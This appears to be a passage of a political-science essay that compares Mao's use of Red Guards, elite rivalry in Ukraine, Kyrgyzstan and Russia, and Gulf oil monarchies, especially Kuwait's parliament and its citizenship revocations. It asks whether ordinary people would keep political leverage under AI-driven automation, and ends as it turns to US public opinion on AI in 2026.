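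A few people did very well, including Wang Hongwen, who served in the national leadership until his arrest soon after Mao's death in 1976. In terms of selectorate theory, Mao used outsiders to purge his winning coalition, then gave a handful of the outsiders places in it.

### Which contributions machines could replace

The crowds disrupted the party's work by occupying offices and holding officials captive. A faction with capable AI could disrupt its rivals' work by locking them out of their computer systems. If machines also ran the government, crowds occupying offices would disrupt very little.

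Crowds also humiliated Mao's rivals at mass rallies, where officials had to confess their errors in front of people who used to obey them. AI could fabricate confessions and spread them widely, but it could not easily reproduce the experience of facing a hostile crowd of one's own students or employees. However, a faction that can remove a rival by force has little need to humiliate him.

Invented supporters would probably have served Mao almost as well as real ones in 1966, although the claim to speak for the masses seems harder to replace because it is supposed to come from real people. Nobody counted each group's supporters. A group could form in two hours and call itself the workers' representative, and leaders in Beijing decided which groups to believe.

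The army's contributions would be the easiest to automate. In 1966 it protected the Red Guards by standing aside. In 1967 it decided which rebels could govern, and in 1968 it helped suppress the rest. Mao could probably have used soldiers to arrest Liu at the start, but he would then have depended heavily on his generals, and Wuhan showed that a general might have his own preferences. Machines that obeyed only Mao would have removed that risk. He would have had less reason to call on the public and could have sent people home more easily afterwards.

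The fear that made officials overthrow their superiors would be harder to automate. A leader could use it wherever people still held posts they could lose. But he could do so by threatening officials directly, without involving the public.

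## Ukraine and its neighbors: rivalry because no group could win

Mao could send his rebels home because he kept the army. Several presidents who took power when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 had no force as dependable, so their rivals kept competing. The political scientist Lucan Way argues in *Pluralism by Default* that governments often lose elections and face criticism in newspapers only because their rulers lack the organization to rig the vote or censor the press. He adds that the same weakness may prevent a stable democracy.

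### What a ruler needs to shut rivals out

Way (2008), in *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, compares rulers in the region who fell to protests with those who survived them. He thinks that where ties to Western Europe and the United States were weak, a ruler was much safer with at least one of three things. A ruling party with a shared ideology or history keeps allies loyal when the ruler looks weak. Security forces that have won a war are willing to face large crowds. Control of the economy lets a ruler cut off his opponents' money. In Belarus the state controlled about 80% of the economy, and most of the opposition activists Way met there were jobless or made a living from small trade.

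| Ruler | Strength | Weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ter-Petrosian, Armenia, 1996 | Soldiers and veterans who had won a war | No strong ruling party | Put down protests by more than 100,000 people |
| Lukashenka, Belarus, 2006 | State control of the economy | No ruling party | Outlasted protests over a fraudulent election |
| Shevardnadze, Georgia, 2003 | Little, after his party broke up in 2001–02 | Police unpaid for three months | Fled from crowds in the tens of thousands |
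| Kuchma, Ukraine, 2004 | Well-paid police | Quarreling allies and independent business owners | Lost after a three-week mass protest |
| Akayev, Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | None of the three | Police who often bought their own fuel and uniforms | Fled during a rally of about 10,000 |

The size of the protests did not reliably predict whether a government fell. Way and Levitsky (2006), in *Pigs, Wolves and the Evolution of Post-Soviet Competitive Authoritarianism, 1992-2005*, compare protesters to the wolf in the children's story, who could blow down the houses of straw and sticks but not the one of brick. They admit that a ruler's strength is hard to judge in advance, so there is a risk of calling a government weak only because it fell. Later events provide a partial test of Way's account. In 2008 he named Armenia and Belarus as the most vulnerable of the surviving governments because their ruling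 parties were weak. Armenia's leader resigned amid mass protests in 2018, but Belarus's Lukashenka stayed in power through even larger ones in 2020 with loyal police and Russian support.

### Whom the networks expect to win

Hale (2016), in *25 Years After the USSR*, explains the same politics by how factions choose sides. He describes the factions as networks of personal acquaintances that reach into ministries, companies, television and several parties at once. No network can rely on the courts to protect it if it loses power, so each tries to be on the winning side. If the networks all expect the same patron to win, they gather around him and compete only for his favor. Politics becomes more open when they split into roughly equal camps.

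Suppose a network gets 30 if it backs the president and he survives, 60 if it backs a challenger who wins, and nothing if it backs the loser. It will stay with the president as long as it thinks his chance of survival is above two-thirds. If something lowers that chance from 70% to 60%, every network in this position has a reason to leave, and each departure lowers his chance further. A strong presidency helps networks settle on one patron, while a leader's approaching retirement makes them look for another. Hale finds that many former Soviet countries have therefore swung back and forth between closed and open politics.

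In Hale's account, popular leaders have shut down political competition most easily, because challengers cannot count on public support against them. Vladimir Putin and Lukashenka were popular before they controlled the media. The public is useful to rival factions while its support is divided or uncertain, but if it rallies to one leader, it may end the rivalry that gave it influence.

### Ukraine in 2004

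Leonid Kuchma, Ukraine's president from 1994, governed through magnates with separate sources of power. Rinat Akhmetov's group in the eastern city of Donetsk had steel and coal, a television channel and the Party of Regions. Viktor Pinchuk, Kuchma's son-in-law, had pipe factories, several channels and another bloc in parliament. Viktor Medvedchuk, the president's chief of staff, led a third party and had influence over two of the most popular channels. Way (2021), in *The party of power*, attributes Ukraine's competitive elections partly to the old elite's lack of a single party and its long-standing regional divisions.

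Early in 2000 Kuchma was popular enough to seek stronger presidential powers, but quarrels among his allies stopped him. Secret recordings then linked him to corruption and illegal arms sales, and by 2002 his approval was in single digits. Viktor Yushchenko, a former prime minister, and Yulia Tymoshenko, a former deputy prime minister, went into opposition. The vast majority of the opposition had been in Kuchma's camp a few years earlier (Way 2005, *Kuchma's Failed Authoritarianism*).

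Some of the magnates' money followed them. Yushchenko's 2004 campaign had an estimated $100 million or more, which paid for offices across the country, transport for poll observers and thousands of video cameras to record fraud. Foreign donors supplied only about 2% of the resources of Pora, the main youth movement. Petro Poroshenko, a confectionery magnate who had left Kuchma's side, owned Channel 5, which reported events differently from the large channels.

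After the first round on October 31, Yushchenko faced Viktor Yanukovych, Kuchma's chosen successor, in a runoff on November 21. The official count gave Yanukovych the victory, and hundreds of thousands of people filled central Kyiv in what became known as the Orange Revolution. The police guarded government buildings but did not clear the streets, so the protesters had to stay for about three weeks, which they could do because the campaign had paid for tents and camp kitchens.

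The Supreme Court ordered a new runoff. On December 8 parliament passed a package that tightened the voting rules and, from 2006, gave parliament rather than the president control over choosing the prime minister and most of the government. Yushchenko won the new vote on December 26, but the weaker presidency left his opponents a way back into government, and Yanukovych became prime minister again in 2006. Hale says constitutions of this kind emerged from the revolutions in Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan as deliberate attempts to prevent a future concentration of power. The deal also reduced how much the magnates could lose in any one election.

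Citizens gained from the rivalry too. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, classed Ukraine as Free from 2005 to 2010, the only former Soviet country outside the Baltic states to earn that rating. Hale calls Ukraine a genuine but highly corrupt democracy, with three roughly equal networks led by Yushchenko, Yanukovych and Tymoshenko. Voters could remove a government and hear it criticized.

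Some of the parties' offers were also financial. Yanukovych's government sharply raised the minimum pension just before the 2004 election. In 2008 Tymoshenko's government paid up to 1,000 hryvnias each, then about $200, to people who had lost savings in the Soviet state bank. Pensioners were prominent among the recipients of both, so these measures are the clearest evidence in the case that rivals will compete for the support of people whose work they do not need. Here the rivals were competing for votes, which mattered because the factions accepted the vote count in most of these years.

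The rivalry did less to make government honest, because each network still expected to enrich its members. It was also less secure than it looked. Kuzio (2005), in *From Kuchma to Yushchenko*, judged that the 2004 elections had completed Ukraine's move from a post-Soviet state to a European one. But Yanukovych won the presidency fairly in 2010 and used his early popularity to install a loyal prime minister, which prepared the way for a return to the old presidential constitution. Another mass protest drove him out in 2014, after security forces had killed dozens of demonstrators.

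### Kyrgyzstan in 2005

In Kyrgyzstan, some businessmen started buying support long before they needed it. Scott Radnitz argues in *Weapons of the Wealthy* that privatization had created rich people who were independent of the government but still feared that it would harass them or take their property. They could not rely on the courts, so they built up followings in their home districts by providing substantial benefits to local people, who would then turn out to defend them.

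These followings became useful in early 2005, when the government disputed or denied several local figures' victories in parliamentary elections. Their supporters protested, at first without coordination. *What Really Happened in Kyrgyzstan?* (Radnitz, 2006) reports that an improvised alliance of opposition leaders and businessmen then linked the protests, while students, civic groups and city dwellers played little part. In the south, police made agreements with protesters to stand aside. A few hundred people were enough to take over regional governments, and in March President Askar Akayev fled the capital.

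People in districts with a rich patron received real benefits before anyone asked them to protest, so they did not have to trust a promise about what a winner would do later. But the patron chose the benefits, and people in villages without a patron had nothing to gain until national politics changed.

The results on that larger question were poor. Nagoya University's *Scott Radnitz, 2010, Weapons of the Wealthy* (2015), a short review of the book, concludes that the uprising restored patronage under a new patron and did not open a more competitive system. Commentators with ties to Akayev, who had an interest in discrediting the uprising, dismissed it as a coup, according to RFE/RL. But the new president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, did concentrate power, and another uprising removed him in 2010. Its leaders adopted a constitution with a weaker presidency, and Hale found the country much more open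 than the rest of Central Asia in 2015. A new constitution in 2021 restored a strong presidency.

Neighboring Uzbekistan shows how much the businessmen mattered. The state there had privatized little, so few people could afford to maintain a following. Radnitz's article *The Color of Money* finds that across the former Soviet Union, business owners paid for protests after fraudulent elections in countries that had privatized, while oppositions elsewhere were smaller and weaker. A government may also avoid privatizing because it is already strong, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of privatization itself.

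### Russia's magnates, before and after 2000

Russia privatized too, and its magnates were at least as rich as Ukraine's. In 1996 they all risked losing their property if the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, won the presidency. Boris Yeltsin's government had already given a small group of bankers a reason to support him by borrowing money from them against shares in some of the most valuable state companies, which the bankers could keep if the government did not repay. Yegor Gaidar, a former acting prime minister, later described this arrangement as a political pact that kept Zyuganov out of the Kremlin.

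The magnates financed Yeltsin's campaign, and two national television channels, NTV and ORT, supported him. Different people controlled the channels, but they wanted the same result, so viewers had little choice. The bankers received property and influence in return. The campaign was designed to persuade ordinary voters, and a united elite can win support this way without bidding for it.

The pact did not last. After a financial crisis in 1998 made Yeltsin look weak, magnates and regional governors moved to a rival alliance under the former prime minister Yevgeny Primakov and Moscow's mayor, Yuri Luzhkov. NTV turned against the Kremlin. For a short time Russians again had competing news and a contested election, but rival factions also rigged votes for different sides in different regions. Way and Levitsky cite the political scientist Steven Fish's phrase for this, "pluralism of falsification."

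Putin, who became president in 2000, set about removing the weaknesses that had made defection easy. He put regional tax offices and police back under central control, strengthened a single ruling party and relied on officials from the security services. By 2003 the Kremlin controlled every national television channel. That year the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and later seized the company. His network's contacts in almost every part of Russian politics could not protect him from prosecutors and courts that answered to the president, and the other magnates came to terms with the Kremlin.

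Russians lost independent television and any realistic chance of voting the president out. Their incomes rose during the oil boom, which helped make Putin popular, but they had no rival to turn to if that growth stopped.

### Ukraine's magnates since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 weakened Ukraine's magnates, which earlier reformers had largely failed to do. Dnes.bg's *Войната срещу Русия унищожава украинската олигархия по-бързо от борбата с корупцията*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in Foreign Policy, says that Akhmetov lost up to 70 companies to occupation and destruction. Martial law suspended much of political life, and the government took control of wartime news. Ukrainian authorities arrested Medvedchuk and later sent him to Russia in a prisoner exchange. In 2023 they arrested Ihor Kolomoisky, another leading magnate, for fraud and money laundering. Akhmetov and Pinchuk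 remained conditional allies of the government, which expected them to help finance the war or face prosecution and the loss of their assets.

Their wealth has held up better than their influence. The same report puts Akhmetov's fortune at $14 billion before the invasion and $7 billion now. Magyar Nemzet's *Elképesztő aránytalanság* (2026), an article in a Hungarian newspaper hostile to Kyiv, cites Forbes estimates of $7.6 billion in 2021, $4.4 billion at the end of 2022 and $7.8 billion in March 2026. The two sources differ on how much he lost, but he remains a multibillionaire by either account. He no longer has a television channel or a parliamentary party with which to challenge a president.

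Rivalry has moved closer to the president. After a corruption scandal forced out Volodymyr Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, several officials gained influence. N1's *Borba za utjecaj oko Zelenskog*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Ukrainska Pravda, says that Zelensky gave the post to Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, partly because the public trusted him. In a July 2026 poll, 61% said they trusted him. The appointment also removed Budanov from the agency that was his base. His feud with the acting head of the security service reportedly led to an armed clash between the two agencies in Kyiv in September 2026, and public trust did not decide the outcome.

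The public still has some leverage of its own. In July 2025 several thousand people protested in Kyiv and other cities when the government tried to bring the anti-corruption agencies under its control, and la diaria's *¿Zelenski, el último oligarca?* credits the protesters with stopping the takeover. The government was short of recruits and depended on foreign allies who cared about corruption, so it had more reason to listen than a self-sufficient state would.

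### Would several groups survive automation?

Way observes that even weak rulers can easily take over oil and gas income, while a varied industrial economy is harder and more expensive to control. Whether several factions survive full automation therefore depends partly on whether automated production is more like oil and gas or more like a varied industrial economy.

Automated industry resembles oil in some ways. A president who seized a Ukrainian steelworks in 2004 needed managers, workers and foreign buyers to keep it going, and its owner knew them better than he did. A plant that runs without staff could work for a new owner the next day. Data centers and power stations are also large and easy to find. But an owner might design machines to obey only him and disable them if someone tried to take them. If factories depended on parts and software from companies that other factions controlled,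 a president who seized one would gain little unless those factions cooperated. In an article on Russia, Hale names diversified economic development as one of the more promising ways out of one-patron rule, though only over a period much longer than a decade.

Control of force probably matters more than the type of industry. Ukraine's magnates had money and television channels but no armies, and they survived because Kuchma could not rely on his allies or on the police to attack a crowd. Automated police would need no wages and make no agreements with protesters, and their commander would not need much of a party. The weaknesses that produced pluralism by default would disappear unless command of the machines was divided.

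If several factions each had armed machines, more than one might survive, but they would have less reason to buy ordinary people's loyalty. Kyrgyzstan's businessmen paid for their neighbors' loyalty because a crowd could protect them from the president, whereas an owner with his own drones could protect himself. Ukrainian pensioners are a better precedent than Kyrgyz villagers because parties wanted their votes, not their presence in the street. That precedent applies only where factions still accept election results.

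## Oil monarchies: courting citizens whose work is not needed

Ukraine's pensioners were a minority in a country that depended on its people's work. The six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman) are closer to the conditions of full automation, because oil and gas fund the state and foreigners fill most of the jobs. Foreign allies, above all the United States, supply much of the defense. Migrant workers offer a ruler some of the advantages of machines, because they produce, they can't vote, and the government can send them home.

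The six countries had 37.1 million workers in 2025, according to Muscat Daily's *GCC workforce expands by 9.4mn; Expats constitute 66.5%* (2026). The 66.5% covers only foreign men. TradeArabia, citing the same regional statistics office, reports that 2.2 million women made up 40.5% of employed citizens. That implies about 5.4 million citizens were working, or roughly 15% of the workforce.

Kuwait is typical. At the end of June 2026, Kuwaitis held 431,385 of its 3.04 million jobs, about 14%, according to official figures published by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The government employed 83% of those Kuwaitis. Citizens earned an average of 1,603 dinars a month, while foreigners earned 356. Only 4.1% of private-company employees were Kuwaiti at the end of 2025, according to Siasat's *Indians remain Kuwait's largest expat workforce in 2025*.

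Many of the government jobs are a way of handing out oil money. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb explains that the number of new posts depends on how many citizens graduate, whether or not the ministries need anyone. People in Kuwait tell stories of new employees who arrive to find no work and no desk. Kuwait's parliament first investigated the problem in 1963.

### The rentier-state argument

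*The Rentier State* (1987), edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, gave rentier state theory its standard form. Beblawi defines a rentier state by four features. Rent, meaning income from something like an oil field rather than from production, dominates the economy. The rent comes from abroad. A few people generate it, while most only share in it or spend it. The government is the main recipient.

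Luciani concluded that a state that lives on taxes needs some cooperation from taxpayers, who can join others in the same position to change the government if they want better treatment. A state that distributes oil money needs little cooperation, and a citizen unhappy with his share does better to seek a personal favor from whoever hands the money out.

This argument is nearly the reverse of the one from elite rivalry, because here citizens compete for the attention of the powerful, who don't need to compete for them. The intelligence curse extends the argument to AI, and statistical work on oil revenue and small coalitions gives it some support. But the argument treats the state as a single distributor. The Gulf's ruling families have many members, and a prince who wants a bigger role might look for allies outside the family. This has happened most often in Kuwait.

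### Kuwait's merchants and the council of 1938

Kuwait's rulers once depended on merchants for money. *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (Herb, 2016) describes how Mubarak, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, freed himself by building a customs house and taxing trade instead of asking for contributions. The merchants stayed rich, and in 1938 they demanded a council with a say in government. *Kuwait on the eve of oil* (Crystal, 1990) lists open divisions in the ruling family, the Al Sabah, among the opportunities that led the merchants to organize.

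Most of the ruler's relatives supported the merchants at first, and so did the British agent, whose government controlled Kuwait's foreign affairs. The ruler, Ahmad al-Jaber, had little choice but to accept an elected council. In June, about 150 eligible voters chose its 14 members. The council then tried to take control of the oil revenue, which turned the British against it. Ahmad dissolved it in December and called a new election with 400 eligible voters, who re-elected 13 of the 14 members. He closed the second council in March 1939.

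His relatives helped him do it, and in return they took most of the senior posts in the new government departments, where they had previously held very few. Rivalry in the family had given the merchants their chance, which they lost once the family settled and the princes could get what they wanted from the ruler directly. Ordinary Kuwaitis, who were not among the 400, were hardly involved on either side.

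The split may have had one delayed benefit. Abdullah al-Salim, a prince who had helped create the council, became ruler in 1950 and later backed a much stronger parliament.

### Salaries, land and new voters

Oil production began in earnest in 1946, and the ruler no longer needed the merchants' taxes. Crystal's chapter *Kuwait after oil* (1990) describes how the rulers of the 1950s replaced their merchant allies with a stronger ruling family and supporters in the wider population. *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), which contains both chapters, describes a tacit trade in which the merchants gave up formal power for wealth. One way the state passed oil money to private owners, including many merchants, was to buy land at high prices and resell plots cheaply. It provided schooling, medical care and government jobs to many more people.

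The ruling family still had opponents, since Arab nationalists had joined the merchants in demanding an elected assembly. In the 1960s and 1970s the government gave citizenship and the vote to large numbers of Bedouin, people from the desert tribes, expecting them to support it against its critics in the city. This enlarged the selectorate while keeping the winning coalition small.

This is the best example in the Gulf of a ruler courting outsiders for support against his rivals. A family that gained citizenship also received housing and a state salary. But many Bedouin men joined the army and the police, so the ruler got armed service as well as votes.

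The loyalty lasted about a generation. By the 2000s, tribal districts were electing some of the government's harshest critics. One of them, Musallam al-Barrak, regularly won more votes than any other politician in the country, according to Herb.

### A parliament that owed more to Iraq than to the princes

Kuwait became independent on June 19, 1961, and within a week Iraq's prime minister claimed it as Iraqi territory. Herb argues that this threat explains why Kuwait, alone among the Gulf monarchies, acquired a powerful parliament. Kuwait could not defend itself, and Britain and Egypt would find it easier to protect a ruling family that visibly had its people's support. In July the emir sent a delegation around the Arab capitals. In Cairo, the merchant members spoke for the delegation to convince President Nasser that Kuwaitis supported the Al Sabah.

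Kuwait's 1962 constitution let a majority of elected deputies remove a minister. The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, overruled his son, who had tried to raise the requirement to two-thirds. Among the other Gulf monarchies, Bahrain required two-thirds and the rest did not provide for such a vote.

Events after the threat receded support Herb's account. The interior ministry stole the 1967 election in at least one district. The ruling family closed parliament in 1976, reopened it in 1981, and closed it again in 1986 after the opposition won a majority. In 1990 the emir replaced it with a council that had little power. After Iraq invaded, opposition leaders met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and offered the exiled family their support in return for a promise to restore the 1962 constitution. Voters elected a new parliament in 1992.

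In 1961 and 1990, Kuwaiti citizens had leverage that didn't depend on their work or fighting. They could withhold their approval, which mattered to the foreign governments that did the fighting. Herb says explicitly that weakness inside the regime was not the cause. He also thinks pressure from Kuwaitis was probably necessary, but it can't have been sufficient, because Bahrain and Dubai had similar pressure without a similar result.

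### What rival princes wanted from deputies

Once parliament existed, it was useful to rival princes. When the emir died in January 2006, his successor, Saad al-Abdullah, was gravely ill. The prime minister, Sabah al-Ahmad, already ran the government, but some of Saad's relatives resisted him. The family normally settled such disputes in private. When it failed to, the cabinet asked parliament to declare Saad unfit, and the deputies voted unanimously to remove him and then approved Sabah. The vote settled the matter without violence because both branches of the family accepted it. Elections serve rival factions in the same way in Przeworski's and Fearon's accounts.

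Kuwaitis received no obvious reward for this service. Later that year, a youth campaign called the Orange Movement got the number of electoral districts cut from 25 to five, which it hoped would make votes harder to buy. Its demonstrations probably did more to achieve this than the succession did. *Political Reforms and the Process of Democratisation in Kuwait 1992-2013* (Al mazkuri, 2017) counts the change among four major reforms after 1991, along with women's suffrage in 2005. An earlier emir had decreed votes for women in 1999, but the all-male parliament, elected only by men, voted the decree down by a wide margin. A week later it rejected a similar bill from its own members by two votes.

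The next contest was between two of Sabah's nephews, Prime Minister Nasser al-Mohammed and Deputy Prime Minister Ahmad al-Fahad. Each was accused of backing members of parliament who attacked the other. Ahmad resigned in June 2011 when members were pressing to question him. Prosecutors then investigated large unexplained deposits in members' bank accounts. In November protesters stormed the parliament building, and Nasser resigned before the end of the month. The opposition won a large majority in the February 2012 election.

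Rivalry made the government easier to attack, but the princes' money went mostly to politicians, probably because they were much cheaper to win over than the public. A prince who wanted to remove a rival minister needed the support of about 25 of the 50 elected deputies. If each cost a million dinars, the total would be 25 million. In January 2011, days after protesters had driven out Tunisia's president, the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars to every citizen and more than a year of free food. With 1.12 million citizens, the cash alone came to 1.12 billion dinars, about 45 times the cost of the deputies. The gift was more likely a response to fear of unrest than a result of rivalry between princes.

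A Kuwaiti court annulled that year's election in June 2012. In October the emir cut the number of votes each person could cast from four to one, which made it harder for opposition candidates to help each other. Herb (2013), in *Kuwait’s Endless Elections*, attributes the opposition's boycotts of the next two elections to anger at changes imposed from above.

### The suspension of parliament and the loss of citizenship

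Mishal al-Ahmad became emir of Kuwait on December 16, 2023. Four days later, he told parliament that it and the cabinet had together harmed the country, singling out the granting of citizenship. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* traces the later campaign of revocations to that speech. He dissolved parliament in February 2024. Kuwaitis elected a new one in April, but he dissolved it on May 10, before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

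The suspension met little open resistance, and the ruling family did not visibly split. Herb argued in 2016 that parliament had become harder to take away, because a whole political class owed its position to elections and many Kuwaitis were proud of having them. Parliament may yet return, but this support has not been enough to prevent a suspension of more than two years.

The government had already begun to withdraw people's citizenship, starting on March 4, 2024, with 11 people, including Hakim al-Mutairi, the exiled founder of an Islamist party. By April 15, 2026, independent monitors of the official gazette had counted 71,059 cases, about 4.6% of all citizens, according to *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026), a report by the human rights group ADHRB. Decrees in June added 2,192 people (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship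 of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). The latest round, on October 5, added another 415, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026).

Another total, from bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026), is more than 50,000 since September 2024. An academic quoted in ADHRB's report estimates 250,000 to 300,000, including spouses, children and grandchildren whose nationality depended on someone else's. That would be about a sixth to a fifth of Kuwait's citizens, who numbered 1.56 million in June according to Madhyamam's *കുവൈത്ത് ജനസംഖ്യ 5.31 ദശലക്ഷം*, an Indian newspaper's summary of the official count.

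Most of those directly affected by Kuwait's citizenship revocations are foreign women who became Kuwaiti by marriage, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities*. The government says it is correcting fraud and enforcing a ban on dual nationality. The first deputy prime minister, Fahad Yousef al-Sabah, has also complained of "purchasing loyalties" through naturalization, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Revokes 12,000 Citizenships in Three Months*. Earlier governments had naturalized Bedouin to win their loyalty.

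Some cases look like punishment. In July 2026 a critic named Al-Hussainan appealed to the emir through the embassy in London on behalf of herself and her family. That evening she learned she had lost her citizenship as well, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents*.

Citizenship in Kuwait brings access to public jobs, housing, benefits and health care, according to Libnanews' *Kuwait mass withdrawals of nationality*. States that live on taxes have an economic reason not to drive out workers, because they lose revenue when they do. Kuwait lacks that reason. As an oil state it can save money by driving workers out, since the average Kuwaiti employee earns about 19,000 dinars a year, mostly from the government. Nothing in the official statements suggests that saving money is the motive, and the government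 has promised to let many of the wives keep their benefits. The number of Kuwaitis in work fell by 17,534 in the year to June 2026, and the withdrawals probably explain part of that.

A vote gives citizens leverage only while nobody can take it away. Kuwait's parliament is currently suspended, and tens of thousands of Kuwaitis have lost their citizenship, so they can no longer call for parliament's return as citizens.

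### King Saud and the Free Princes

Saudi Arabia came close to a textbook case of a losing ruler turning to reformers. In 1958, with the treasury nearly empty, senior princes made King Saud hand most of his powers to his half-brother, Crown Prince Faisal. Faisal made enemies by cutting spending. In December 1960 Saud took back the government with the help of a few younger half-brothers led by Prince Talal, who wanted a constitution and a partly elected national council. Talal became finance minister, and his group was later called the Free Princes.

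That month state radio announced that the cabinet had approved a plan for such a council, then denied it within days. Saud had needed the princes' support to outweigh Faisal in the family, but once back in charge he had no use for the council they wanted. He dismissed Talal in September 1961. The following year Talal went to Cairo and denounced the monarchy, which mostly helped unite the rest of the family.

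Faisal returned to power in Saudi Arabia in October 1962, shortly after officers overthrew the monarchy in neighboring Yemen. He promised a consultative council and abolished slavery, partly because the United States wanted it. The slaves, who had no leverage, were free within months. Senior princes and clerics deposed King Saud in 1964. The promised council first met in 1993, and the king appointed its members.

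The reformers never had much to offer, because no election could confirm that the public supported them. The contest depended on princes, clerics and tribal forces, so an ordinary Saudi who favored a constitution had no way to help Talal win.

### Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi has most of the oil in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies. Its ruling family, the Al Nahyan, replaced one ruler with his brother in 1966, with British help. Power has since passed from father to son and from brother to brother without any contender appealing to the public. When a prince in another emirate, Sharjah, tried to overthrow his brother in 1987, the federation's rulers restored the brother and made the challenger crown prince as compensation. The ruling families negotiated this settlement without involving citizens.

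In 2011, 133 Emiratis petitioned for a fully elected parliament. The authorities arrested several activists, and promised $1.6 billion for water and electricity in the poorer emirates and large pay rises for federal employees. The federation has an assembly, but Herb notes that the seven rulers choose who may vote for it.

Emiratis have done about as well materially as Kuwaitis. *The Wages of Oil* describes similar benefits in Kuwait, the Emirates and Qatar: free health care and university, marriage grants, cheap utilities and help with housing. In 2008, 88% of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector. Kuwaitis did not need rival princes to get salaries, so these benefits are poor evidence of popular leverage. Kuwaitis also had freer speech and a way to question and remove ministers.

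Herb's comparison suggests that rivalry did not give Kuwaitis these rights. Dubai also had a council in 1938, set up by merchants and dissident members of its ruling family. It took over many of the ruler's powers for some months before he suppressed it and drove several of its supporters into exile. Both ruling families had split and both councils had failed, but Kuwait's later parliament came from the Iraqi threat, which Dubai did not share. Qatar fits the same pattern. Princes there seized power from their relatives in 1972 and 1995, but citizens did not gain a parliament that could remove ministers.

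The main competing explanation for Kuwait's strong parliament is its merchant class. Crystal attributes much of the difference between Kuwait and Qatar to Kuwait's stronger merchants, but Herb points out that Dubai and Bahrain had large merchant classes too. In one year of the early twentieth century, steamers called 34 times at Kuwait, 50 times at Dubai and 65 times at Bahrain's main port. Herb finds the timing of Iraq's threats a more convincing cause, though he allows that there may be several routes to a strong parliament. Six countries are too few to rule any of them out.

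In Kuwait in 2006 and 2011, rivalry among princes strengthened the deputies' bargaining position, but only because the constitution had already made the support of a parliamentary majority valuable to the princes. Rival princes in Dubai, Sharjah and Riyadh had no parliament to turn to, so they had to find other allies or settle with each other.

Kuwait's parliament also had critics outside the palace. Herb reports a widespread view, even among Kuwaitis, that it obstructed the unelected cabinet but could not itself govern, and that Kuwait fell behind Dubai and Qatar in building an economy beyond oil. Rulers elsewhere in the Gulf can point to Kuwait's record when their own citizens ask for a vote.

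### Where the analogy fails

Gulf citizens still do some work that their rulers need. In Kuwait, citizens hold 74.7% of government jobs, according to Madhyamam, and many men serve in the army and police. Some of the jobs are nominal, but others are vital. In April 2016, a three-day strike by Kuwaiti oil workers cut production by more than half. The emir suspended parliament in 2024 even though Kuwaitis could still have stopped oil production, which is a discouraging precedent for citizens after full automation, who would have no such power.

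A small citizen population makes generosity easier. An oil income that supports 1.5 million people in comfort would provide little for each of 60 million, although machines might produce enough for far more people than oil can. Citizens and rulers are also more likely to know each other. Kuwait's merchants descend largely from the families that founded the town with the Al Sabah in the eighteenth century, and tribal and family ties run through the other emirates. Rulers may be paying citizens as relatives and neighbors as much as they are paying them as subjects. The public fares worse where these ties are weaker, as in Bahrain, where the Sunni ruling family excludes the Shia majority of citizens from most political power.

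Citizens probably benefit from having migrants rather than machines do the work. A ruling family surrounded by a foreign majority has a reason to keep its own people loyal, and citizens share its interest in controlling the foreigners. Owners of machines would have no foreign majority to worry about, so they might value a loyal public less.

Foreign patrons have both helped and hindered representative government in the Gulf. British officials helped to create the Kuwaiti council of 1938, then helped to end it, and they kept Bahrain's merchants from getting one. In 1961 and 1990, the need for foreign protection made citizens' support valuable to Kuwait's ruling family, the Al Sabah. A state that could defend itself with machines would not need to impress foreign protectors, so citizens' support, the one asset that reliably won Kuwaitis a parliament, would lose most of its value.

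## AI companies and governments competing for public opinion

The Gulf's rulers seldom had to compete for their citizens' approval. In the United States in 2026, AI companies, their investors and politicians competed openly for public approval because a congressional election was approaching and most voters distrusted the industry. Some relied on persuasion, such as advertising and slogans. Others offered concessions, though few of these were funded or legally binding.

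### What the polls measured

Most Americans wanted limits on AI before the first campaign ads ran. In September 2025, 80% of adults told Gallup that the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected it to increase the number (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*).

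Much of the anger was directed at data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. People can see them, and many blame them for higher electricity bills. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed building data centers in their own communities, including 52% of Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In a poll Heatmap published the same month, 75% were opposed.

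Polls gave different pictures of how much data centers mattered to voters, depending on the question. In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 23% said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. A voter can call many things a major factor, so the October question is probably the better guide to how many votes the issue could move by itself.

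Voters also had no clear favorite on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, slightly more of them trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), but the Republicans lost heavily seven weeks later.

### Two committees with opposite aims

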